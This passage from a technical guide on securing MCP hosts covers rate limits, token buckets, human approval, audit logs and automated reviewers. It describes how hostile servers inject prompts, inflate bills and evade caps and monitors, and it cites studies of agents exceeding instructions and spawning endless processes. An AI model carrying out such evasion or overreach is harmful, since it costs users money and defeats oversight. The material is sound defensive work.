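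Grouping the alerts by server may make an attack easier to spot. If all ten hostile requests came from one server, the nine alerts about it would stand out, provided that the false alerts were spread over many other servers. But a classifier may repeatedly flag a harmless server because of how it formats its text, so a cluster of alerts justifies an investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

### Why fixed rules hold up better

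A classifier judges wording, which an attacker can vary endlessly, but rewriting fields and isolating the run don't depend on wording. If the user's emails aren't in the prompt, no phrasing can make the model repeat them, and a model without tools can't write a file. An attacker gains little from studying these rules because they don't rely on a judgement that the attacker could influence.

Fixed rules also have more predictable side effects. They treat legitimate and malicious requests alike, so if they block a system prompt or a longer reply that a tool needs, the developer will find out in testing, whereas a classifier may work for weeks and then block a harmless file.

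The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends input sanitisation, guardrails and context isolation against prompt injection in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), and warns that safety classifiers and a model's trained refusals are "not ironclad". Liu also recommends using a detector alongside defences built into the system. For a host with limited time, it makes sense to build the isolation first and add a classifier afterwards.

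However, isolation does little to keep replies accurate, and replies may be the easier target. In the adaptive tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded 41% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that had to change something in the application, such as a file or a message, succeeded 8% and 29% of the time. Isolation can block those changes, but a poisoned file can still lead the agent to write a false summary, without any tool call, data theft or phrase that a scanner would recognise.

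## Caps on rate, tokens and rounds

A cap limits requests, tokens or spending regardless of how a prompt is worded, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing. But it applies equally to attacks and legitimate use, and anything below the limit gets through.

The Model Context Protocol has recommended since its first revision, 2024-11-05, that clients limit the rate of sampling. The 2026-07-28 revision keeps this advice and also recommends that both clients and servers limit the number of steps in a tool loop. Neither revision suggests values for these limits, so every host developer has to choose them.

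Many implementers may not have set any caps. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software for four kinds of cost safeguard and found at least one in only 71. This is weak evidence about hosts, where a cap on a hostile server has to be.

### What a host can count

The limits in this table are illustrations.

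| What the host counts | Example limit | What the limit controls | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4 per server | Sudden bursts | A slow, steady stream |
| Output tokens per request | 1,000 | The length of one completion | Many short requests |
| Rounds per call | 5 | How often a server can ask again | Several requests in one round |
| Requests per call | 6 | All the sampling in one call | Repeated calls |
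| Tool-loop steps | 5 | The length of an agent loop | Long output at each step |
| Money per server | $0.50 a day | The total bill | One cheap request that contains an injection |

Cost is the most useful total to track because it combines the other counts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, recommends tracking the cumulative cost of each session. The cost of a request is its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 2.6 cents.

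The host can calculate the most tokens a request could use before it runs the model, because it knows the length of the prompt and sets the limit on the reply. If it reserves that many tokens from the server's budget and returns the unused ones afterwards, the server can't exceed its budget. A host that checks only after each run can exceed the budget by the number of tokens used in one run.

### The token bucket

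The token bucket is a common rate-limiting algorithm. Its "tokens" are permits to send a request, not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them.

The bucket holds up to *B* credits and gains *r* credits per second. When a request arrives, the host does the following:

1. It adds the credits earned since the last update, but never goes above *B*.
2. If the bucket holds at least one credit, the host takes one and serves the request.
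3. Otherwise it refuses the request or makes it wait.

Suppose a server's bucket holds four credits, starts full and gains one credit every 15 seconds. The host refuses any request that finds less than one credit:

| Time | Requests | Credits available | Served | Refused | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 s | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 15 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
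| 60 s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 120 s | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

By 120 seconds the bucket would have reached five credits, but it can hold only four. The server can therefore save enough credits for a small burst, which suits a tool that summarises a few files at once, but not for a large one.

A bucket that starts full with *B* credits and refills at *r* credits a second can serve at most *B* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds. A bucket that holds four credits and refills at four a minute can therefore serve up to eight requests in the first minute and 244 in the first hour. A host that wants a strict limit of four in any minute can use a sliding window, which counts the requests served in the last 60 seconds. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies this method for limiting each agent's tool calls.

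A host can also deduct credits from a server's allowance by size, for instance one credit per 1,000 tokens. Otherwise a request for a single word uses as much of the allowance as a request for a long story.

### Default limits in the development kits

Three of the official Model Context Protocol SDKs (TypeScript, Python and Ruby) limit the client to 10 rounds by default. If the server requests more, the call fails with an error.

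The advice to developers in the Python error message, documented in Model Context Protocol's *mcp*, is to raise the limit or handle the rounds by hand. This is reasonable for a long form but bad advice if a hostile server caused the error, and the message includes no warning about that possibility.

The C# kit's limit is less clear. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, a guide from shortly before the 2026-07-28 revision became final, gives a limit of 10 rounds, but only for the code that lets new servers work with older clients. It tells developers whose tools need more rounds to require the new revision, and mentions no limit under that revision. The equivalent code in the Ruby kit stops after 8 rounds. This compatibility code runs on the server, so a hostile server can remove the limit.

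A cap on rounds also ends loops that a server causes by mistake. The Python guide warns about questions that contain a timestamp or a live exchange rate. The question changes every time, so the server rejects each answer as out of date and asks again until the client's limit ends the call.

A limit of ten rounds is more than most tools need. The bug-tracking example in the proposal for multi round-trip requests needed two, and the sample code in the TypeScript guide sets the limit to three.

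### A round can contain many requests

The kits count rounds, but one round can contain several requests. In the official Model Context Protocol example, a single round contains a request for the user's GitHub name and another for a completion about the capital of France. The specification sets no maximum number of requests per round, and none of the guides to the four kits mentions one. The Python client answers every request it finds.

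The most output that one tool call can cause is therefore:

rounds × requests per round × output tokens per request

A single call could produce 200,000 tokens with 10 rounds, 5 requests per round and 4,000 tokens per request. The default cap limits only the number of rounds. The server sets the other two numbers unless the host limits them, and 50 requests per round would raise the total to 2 million tokens.

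The model can also call the tool again. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists main-loop limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps for three agent setups. An agent that called the hostile tool once in each of 40 turns could produce 8 million output tokens, which would cost $80 at an assumed $10 per million. The default cap on rounds wouldn't prevent this, though a real attack would probably hit another limit first, such as the model provider's.

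A host can fix this by counting requests as well as rounds. In the Python kit, the developer has to turn off the automatic loop and write something like this:

```python
rounds = requests = 0
result = await session.call_tool(name, args, allow_input_required=True)

while isinstance(result, InputRequiredResult):
    wanted = result.input_requests or {}
    rounds += 1
    requests += len(wanted)
    if rounds > 5 or requests > 6:
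        raise CallRefused(name)

    answers = {key: fulfil(item) for key, item in wanted.items()}
    result = await session.call_tool(
        name, args,
        input_responses=answers,
        request_state=result.request_state,
        allow_input_required=True,
    )
```

A limit of six requests per call and 1,000 tokens per request lowers the worst case from 200,000 tokens per call to 6,000. The developer can also set a time limit on the loop so that a server can't keep a call going for hours.

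A rate limiter at a gateway between the client and the server can't count sampling requests if it reads only HTTP headers, because those requests are inside the server's replies. It can still count the client's calls. Model Context Protocol explains that under the 2026-07-28 revision, every HTTP request from the client has headers with its method and name, so the limiter doesn't need to read the contents. Each retry is a new call, so the limiter also counts rounds correctly.

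Input needs a limit too, because `maxTokens` applies only to the reply. When a server uses tools in sampling, it resends the whole history at each step. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this kind of growth in ordinary conversations. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *T*, the total input over *N* steps is *NP* + *TN*(*N* − 1)/2. With a first prompt of 1,000 tokens and 2,000 more at each step, doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 quadruples the total input from 100,000 tokens to 400,000.

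### What a cap does against repeated injection attempts

For independent attempts, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, gives these chances of at least one success:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 67% | 67% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The second row uses roughly the success rate that Maloyan and Namiot measured for sampling attacks on models from 2024. No cap can help much at that rate, because the first request usually succeeds. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a host could keep the overall chance of an attack succeeding below 10% by allowing at most five attempts. If a better model or filter cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the host could allow 105 attempts and stay below 10%.

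Real attempts aren't independent, and published tests show how far off the formula can be. Anthropic's model reports give success rates for repeated attempts, many of them from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

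| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in 90% of situations and work 20% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 10% of situations, while the formula predicts 87%.

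An attacker who learns from each failure pushes the risk the other way, as the revised browser attacks by Chen and colleagues showed.

Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reports that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. The share of environments where at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

The choice of model can matter more than the cap. Schneier reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5, so a host running Sol would gain more by switching to Opus 5 than by cutting its cap from 15 attempts to one.

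These figures are from July 2026, and newer models may do better. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic report, notes a further improvement. None of these tests used sampling requests, so the rates for sampling could be quite different.

A host can improve on a simple cap by blocking a server once a filter catches it. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 50% chance of triggering an alarm, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the host blocks the server at the first alarm, the attacker's chance of succeeding is at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.50), or about 4%, however many attempts the cap allows.

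But blocking a server after one alarm is harsh. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest server that sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of being blocked. Blocking at the third alarm cuts that to about 8%, but raises the attacker's chance of success to about 11%. These figures assume that attempts and alarms are independent, so an honest server that the filter keeps flagging would be more likely to be blocked.

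### Attacks that inflate the bill

An attacker who wants to run up a large bill has to generate heavy model usage, and research from 2026 shows that a hostile server can do this even without sampling.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made ordinary MCP tools expensive to use by editing only the text that the model reads. The edited text divides the job into several numbered segments and requires the model to call the tool again for each one, writing out a long list of numbers each time. If the model shortens the list, the tool returns a request for it again. After the last segment, the tool returns the correct answer, so the user may notice only the delay and the bill.

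The attack increased output on all six models tested. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 output tokens per question to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was to about 65 times as many. The agents still finished most tasks. Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2% under attack and 98.1% without it. The monitors that checked the agent's output and actions caught fewer than 3% of the attacks, since writing numbers isn't harmful in itself.

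Zhou and colleagues also tried caps on tokens and tool calls. These limited the cost but didn't stop the attack, which adapted to use as much of the budget as possible. The attack needed only about six tool calls, so a limit of ten would never take effect on its own. Limiting each model run to 1,000 tokens would cut off the lists, but the tool would then request them again, so the host would also need the limit on calls. With both limits, the model could write at most about 10,000 tokens.

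The study used a simulated agent, simple tasks and models that are now old, so the exact multiples matter less than the method, which needs no hidden code or obviously malicious instruction.

Zhang and colleagues studied a different cost, that of reading the same text repeatedly. A hostile tool returns a long, padded result that includes a suggestion to make another call. The host keeps the result in the conversation, so the user pays for the model to read it again at every later step.

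In the reported attacks, total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first model call. This ratio exaggerates the severity of the attack because the sessions began with a trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens. The dollar costs are more informative. The 69 attack sessions with a known price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive honest session cost $0.025. At that average, a thousand attack sessions would cost about $820.

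They also cite two other studies from 2026. One found increases of up to 142 times when MCP tools made an agent loop. The other tested a malicious add-on in a realistic setup of the agent OpenClaw and found increases of 6 to 7 times, which may be a better guide to ordinary use.

Reviewing a tool's code may not reveal a wasteful loop. *OverServe* (2026) studies tools and prompts designed together to waste an agent's resources. It includes an AI code reviewer instructed to treat it as normal for a tool to suggest that the caller use other tools and then check again. Many legitimate tools do this, and an attacker can build a loop from the same steps.

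Caps are worth having even without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. A retry that costs a few cents can repeat until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. The collection doesn't show how common such overruns are, because it includes only projects where one happened. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with access to email, Discord and files readily started background processes with no end point, even after harmless requests.

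### How an attacker gets around a cap

The simplest way for a server to get around a rate limit is to send requests slowly. A server limited to four requests a minute can still send 5,760 in a day if the agent's calls to it stay open or the agent keeps calling it. A host therefore needs a daily or monthly cap as well as a rate limit. It also has to keep the count itself across calls, because a counter that resets with each call gives the server a new allowance.

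An attacker can also watch for the limit and stay just below it. Zhang and colleagues tested one attack that started with small results and increased their size later, and another that adjusted the size according to whether the agent kept going. Both did less damage than the direct attack, which cost the victim an average of $1.43 per priced session, compared with $0.53 for the slow increase and $0.34 for the adaptive attack. Each average comes from fewer than 20 sessions, so the differences are approximate.

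A server can get around a limit on the size of each request by splitting a job into small requests, but a cap on the server's total still catches this. Splitting an injection across requests is harder, because the specification advises against keeping a sampling request's messages for later requests. If the host follows this advice, the model sees only the current part unless the server sends the parts together, in which case the filter can read them together too. Tool results, however, build up in the main conversation, so an attacker could put half of an instruction in one result and half in the next.

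Some hosts check for repeated tool calls instead of counting steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that compares each tool call with the last 20 and detects a loop within three identical calls. The developers added this check because step limits had been too coarse to catch an agent that kept trying to read a missing file. It works well for accidental loops, but a hostile tool can avoid it by changing one argument each time, as Zhou and colleagues' attack does with the segment number.

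Using several limits together makes evasion harder. Zhang and colleagues combined limits on prompt size, prompt growth, tool calls and spending. The middle of their three settings allowed 50,000 tokens, 15 tool calls and $0.10 per session. All three settings stopped every one of the 41 recorded attacks they replayed. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, they also designed seven sequences to test the limits. Most of these kept prompt growth low enough to avoid the limit on it. The most expensive reached $0.105 before a limit stopped it.

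They also tested a spending limit that rises from $0.10 to as much as $0.16 when the host confirms that the task has made progress. Reports of progress from the tool or the model don't raise the limit. This lets long, legitimate tasks spend more without letting a hostile server raise its own limit.

Limits per server have another weakness, because an attacker who runs several servers gets an allowance for each. This attack is harder in MCP than on an open website, since the user has to connect each server, but a single package could install several at once. A host should also set an overall limit, and could give new servers a smaller allowance. It should count usage by the connection the user set up, not by the name the server reports, which the server can change.

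A limit in a single user's host can't stop an attacker from trying once on each of many users. If an injection works 2% of the time and 1,000 people have installed the server, sending one request to each of them would produce about 20 successes. Only someone who can compare reports from many hosts, such as the host's developer or the operator of a server directory, is likely to notice the pattern.

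### When one server uses up everyone's allowance

An overall limit can let one server block the others. Suppose five servers share a bucket that refills at 20 credits a minute. A hostile server that sends requests constantly can take nearly every credit as soon as it appears. The cap still protects the user's money, but the other four servers stop working. A badly written server could cause the same problem by accident.

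The host can prevent this by giving each server its own bucket with four credits a minute. The hostile server can then use only its own share, but a busy, honest server can't use credits that the others don't use. As a compromise, the host can guarantee each server a small share and let the servers compete for the rest.

The main conversation also needs a guaranteed share of the rate limit and budget. The host usually pays for the user's questions and the servers' sampling requests from the same account, so a server that uses up either one can leave the user unable to continue.

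Companies that run models on their own hardware face a similar problem, and a spending limit may not solve it. When Zhou and colleagues ran their attack, legitimate work on the same machine slowed to about half its normal speed. In the worst case it fell from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738. The attack's long replies filled the memory that the model uses to keep track of text in progress. These companies should also limit how many requests each server can have running at once.

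## Human approval and audit logs

A request can pass every filter and stay within every rate limit even if the user never wanted it. A person who knows the task may spot such a request. Since 2024, the Model Context Protocol has recommended that a user be able to refuse a sampling request, read and edit its prompt, and review the reply before the server receives it.

### The two review points

Under the 2026-07-28 revision, both reviews take place between the server's request and the client's next call:

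```
Server returns a sampling request
  → Review 1: the user approves, edits or refuses the prompt
  → Host runs the model
  → Review 2: the user approves, edits or withholds the reply
  → Client repeats the call with the reply attached
```

A user who refuses a request at the first review avoids the cost of a reply, because the model hasn't run yet. By the second review, the user has paid for the reply but can still keep it from the server, so this is the last chance to stop a theft of data. Either review would have exposed the hidden story in Unit 42's first demonstration if the user had read the whole text. Neither review covers the tool result that the server writes afterwards.

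### What the protocol leaves to the application

The Model Context Protocol specification words all of this advice as "should", which makes it a recommendation, and leaves the interface to the developer. Nobody outside the host can check whether a person reviewed anything, because the reply to the server has no field for approval.

The development kits don't check for human approval either. A developer registers a function, called a handler, and the kit runs it whenever a sampling request arrives. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client callbacks*, a guide to the Python kit, the developer runs the model and "the SDK only carries the request". The guide's sample handler returns "The answer is 42." without asking anyone. It is only a teaching example, but a developer who replaces that line with a call to a real model has a working client with no approval step. Registering the handler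 also declares the sampling capability, so a server can't distinguish this client from one that shows every prompt to the user.

A software kit can make approval easier to build. TurboMCP's *MCP-Compliant Client-Side Sampling Support*, part of a third-party kit for Rust, has a separate function for each review point. The second function, which reviews the model's reply, is easy to misuse because the kit sends the reply unchanged if the function returns nothing. To withhold a reply, the developer has to return an error. The kit also includes a handler for tests and demonstrations that approves everything and writes a warning to the program's log, which the user may never see.

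### Approving a request, a server or a rule

A host can ask for approval at different times:

| The user approves | What the user can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | The actual prompt and reply | People stop reading frequent prompts |
| A server, once | The server's name and reputation | Covers prompts that nobody has seen, including any sent after an attacker takes over the server |
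| A rule, in advance | A kind of request, such as short ones without tools | Anything that fits the rule gets through |

VS Code asks the user to approve sampling once per server. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looks at agent actions in general and compares 15 systems, most of which ask about each command or call. Others, such as Cursor, ask only when they estimate that the risk is high. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Copilot CLI and OpenAI's coding agent Codex let the user approve an action once or grant wider permission for a session or longer.

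Given that choice, many people grant far more than they need to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules cover Python or another interpreter, which can run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. One person had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safety checks switched off.

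The same mistake is easy to make with sampling, because clicking "Always allow this server" takes less thought than writing a rule that allows only short requests without tools.

### How often people approve

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced an automated alternative to the prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

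Most of a coding agent's commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they don't approve everything out of habit. To measure users' attention, a study has to include approval requests that they should refuse.

Anthropic arranged such a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of the testers' own files were at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it made the automated alternative the default.

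Other research supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Better code might explain some of this, but approval rose with each reviewer's experience, not simply with the date. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects.

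In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully checked the agent's code, 61% did so. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since the rate was 70% among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

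### Whether reviewers notice an attack

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. The 303 participants did ordinary tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly manipulated, using prompt injection in five of the nine scenarios. In one scenario, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates.

Participants who saw only a notice at the start spotted something odd 8.6% of the time. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25%. The alert helped much more when people could easily check the answer. It raised detection from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel task that required comparing prices and routes. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.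 The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and a real host would need a detector to identify such output.

A person reviewing a sampling request can see the text that might mislead the model, whereas these participants usually saw only what the agent produced. An instruction to talk like a pirate is easy to spot on its own, but much harder to spot in the middle of a long source file. Nobody seems to have measured how often users notice an injection in a sampling request.

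The reply may be harder to judge than the prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked work by AI agents for hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected output, but often in ways that could not have exposed the defects, and they were about as confident on the tasks where they missed more. A poisoned summary is hard to check in the same way, because the user asked for it to avoid reading the file and can't tell that it's false without doing so.

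### When a prompt can still work

People review more reliably when they have little to read and know what to look for. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's long-term memory. Automated screens let 13 through, including one that told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. Human reviewers then found and removed all 13, though a perfect score on so few items is consistent with a true detection rate of about 80%. The reviewers were also reading short rules as a routine check, not while trying to finish another task.

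The wording of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had let actions run without review in 80 cases, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands.

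Repeated prompts teach people to accept them, but making prompts rare isn't enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Prompts also have to be about something the user can check in a few seconds.

For sampling, the host could ask the user only about unusual requests, such as a server's first one, one with tools, or one whose instructions differ from those the user approved before. It could show the server's name and the tool call, and highlight the new instructions. The host has to build this display from the actual request. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) warns that many approval designs take their text from the model or a web page, which lets an attacker describe a harmful action as harmless. A hostile server would do the same if the host displayed the server's description of its request.

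### Automated reviewers

Another way to make approval prompts rare is to let a second model answer most of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast classifier checks each risky action and leans towards blocking, and a slower step then reconsiders whatever it flagged. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a separate agent judges actions that would cross the limits of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the denied cases, which left three questions for the user.

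The companies report these error rates:

| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 9.7% |
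| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections of three serious kinds | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | The same test with deletion and tampering included | Missed 9.8% |

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people usually approved. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A careful expert might add more than the testers did. Anthropic wrote when it launched auto mode that the feature was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

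Auto mode did worse in an independent test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the missed actions were file edits within the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The researchers deliberately chose difficult scenarios, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work, but it shows how much can bypass a reviewer that checks only certain actions.

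Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

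Neither reviewer is a ready-made defence for sampling. Claude Code doesn't accept sampling requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists MCP tool calls among the actions the Codex reviewer checks, but doesn't mention sampling. Claude Code's auto mode resists injection partly because its classifier never reads tool output, where hostile text usually arrives. A sampling reviewer would have to read the hostile text, because the request itself would contain it. The Codex reviewer reads tool output, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

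Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit catches an agent that mixes harmless requests with harmful ones, which the first limit can miss because each approval resets the count of consecutive denials. A host could easily apply both limits to each server's sampling requests.

### What an audit record should hold

If a hostile request gets past every reviewer, a log can still help the user find out what happened. The protocol's own logging feature is no use for this, because it carries messages that servers write themselves, and the 2026-07-28 revision deprecates it. The host has to keep its own record. For a request from a tool like Unit 42's `code_summarizer`, it might look like this:

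| What to record | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `code-tools`, with the connection the user set up | Other requests from the same source |
| Originating call | `code_summarizer`, with its arguments | A prompt that doesn't fit the task |
| Full prompt as received | All messages, the system prompt and any tools | The injected instruction |
| Edits | System prompt replaced, limit cut from 2,000 tokens to 400 | What the model actually read |
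| Model and tokens | The model's name, 6,000 tokens in and 390 out | The cost, and which model the attack fooled |
| Reply | The text before and after review | What the server learned |
| Decision | Approved by a standing rule, with the time | A rule that is too broad |

Under the 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the host can tell which call a request came from, but on older connections it may have to guess if several calls are open at once.

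### What a log reveals and what it can't prevent

A log is most useful against attacks that take many requests. A server that steals computing power leaves prompts unrelated to its tools, and one that tries different injections leaves a series of slightly different prompts. A log can also expose a server that hides extra output. If the model wrote a summary and a story but the tool result contains only the summary, the server must have removed the rest.

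When an attack needs only one request, the log mainly helps with the clean-up. It can show which password the server has already received, so that the user knows to change it, or which conversation picked up a lasting instruction and needs to be discarded. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system that monitors agents' behaviour, has a similar limit. It raises an alert only after an agent's action crosses a boundary, so a planted change can go unnoticed until the agent acts on it. In tests with malicious add-ons, the agent carried out the injected behaviour in 18 of 25 runs.

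Some attacks leave little trace even in a complete log. A false summary looks like any other, and the log can't show what a server did with the model's reply.

Logs help only if someone reads them, and in the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Automatic alerts for unusual totals or repeated refusals would probably catch more than occasional reading would.

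### VS Code's sampling log and model controls

VS Code has such a log, but only in its older Local harness, where the editor itself manages the connection to each server. The "Show Sampling Requests" option, reached through the command "MCP: List Servers", opens the log. Another option, "Configure Model Access", limits the models a server may use. The user could restrict an unfamiliar server to a cheap model or to one that resists injection well, but these aims can conflict because the cheapest model may also be the easiest to fool.

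Visual Studio Code has deprecated the Local harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. Neither control applies to sampling in the newer Copilot harness, and the documentation describes no replacement. Users who move to the Copilot harness can still approve or reject each server, but they lose the easiest way to check the requests an approved server has sent.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

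The full prompt is the most useful and most sensitive part of the log. If a server requests a summary of a contract, the log keeps a copy of the contract even if the user deletes the original. A company that collects logs from all its staff would gather many such documents in one place. On a personal computer, a local server that can read the user's files may also be able to read the log, including prompts from other servers.

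The Model Context Protocol specification requires both client and server to handle sensitive data "appropriately" but doesn't define the word. It also advises against keeping a request's messages for later requests. This advice seems to concern the model's input in later requests, though a strict reader could apply it to logs too.

A host can reduce the risk by deleting full prompts after a few days and keeping the server, call, token counts and decision for longer. It can also keep a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), so that an investigator can check whether a server sent a particular known prompt. But changing a single character changes the hash, and a hash can't reveal a new attack. An attack discovered after the full prompts are deleted will therefore be hard to reconstruct.

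Stored prompts can also cause a second injection. Codex keeps its review transcripts in a local folder, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing its permissions. If a host's sampling log contains a hostile prompt, an agent that analyses the log will read that prompt and may have more tools than the model had the first time. The analysis should therefore run without tools that can change files or send data.

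## What the restrictions cost in completed tasks and delay

Filters, caps and approval prompts also affect benign servers, so they can slow down or block work that the user asked for. How much work they delay or block depends on what a server uses sampling for.

### What honest servers use sampling for

*Secret MCP*, which writes design specifications from screenshots, is a well-documented case. The user enters a search, and one tool call can cover up to ten websites from a design gallery. For each site, the server cuts the screenshots into tiles, measures the main colours and sends one sampling request with the images and a list of 19 sections that the document must contain. It saves each document before starting the next, so the sites stay separate and one failure doesn't affect the rest.

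The requests from discord-mcp are much simpler. Its five tools summarise a channel, classify the mood of messages, pick out topics, flag possible spam or abuse, and draft a reply. AI SDK's *MCP Sampling AI Provider* documents a library for building tools of this kind. Its examples include a translator, a recipe generator that returns data in a fixed format, and a weather tool that can call the model up to five times.

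The table shows how some of the restrictions would affect three of these uses. The entries are inferences from how the software works, not test results.

| Restriction | Secret MCP | discord-mcp | Weather tool built with the AI SDK library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat `includeContext` as "none" | Works | Works | Works |
| Refuse the `tools` field | Works | Works | Works |
| Replace the system prompt | Probably works | Probably works | Fails |
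| Accept text only | Fails | Works | Works |
| Allow 1,000 output tokens per request | Fails | Mostly works | Works |
| Allow 6 requests per call | Stops after six sites | Works | Works |
| Refuse all sampling | Needs another way to reach a model | The host's model does the work | Fails |

Refusing extra context costs these servers nothing, because they put everything the model needs into the prompt.

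The AI SDK library uses the system prompt to tell the model which tools it has and what format to reply in. A host that replaces the prompt would therefore break the weather tool and probably the recipe generator, but not the translator. Refusing the `tools` field wouldn't affect any of them. The library's documentation refers to the 2025-06-18 revision, when sampling had no such field.

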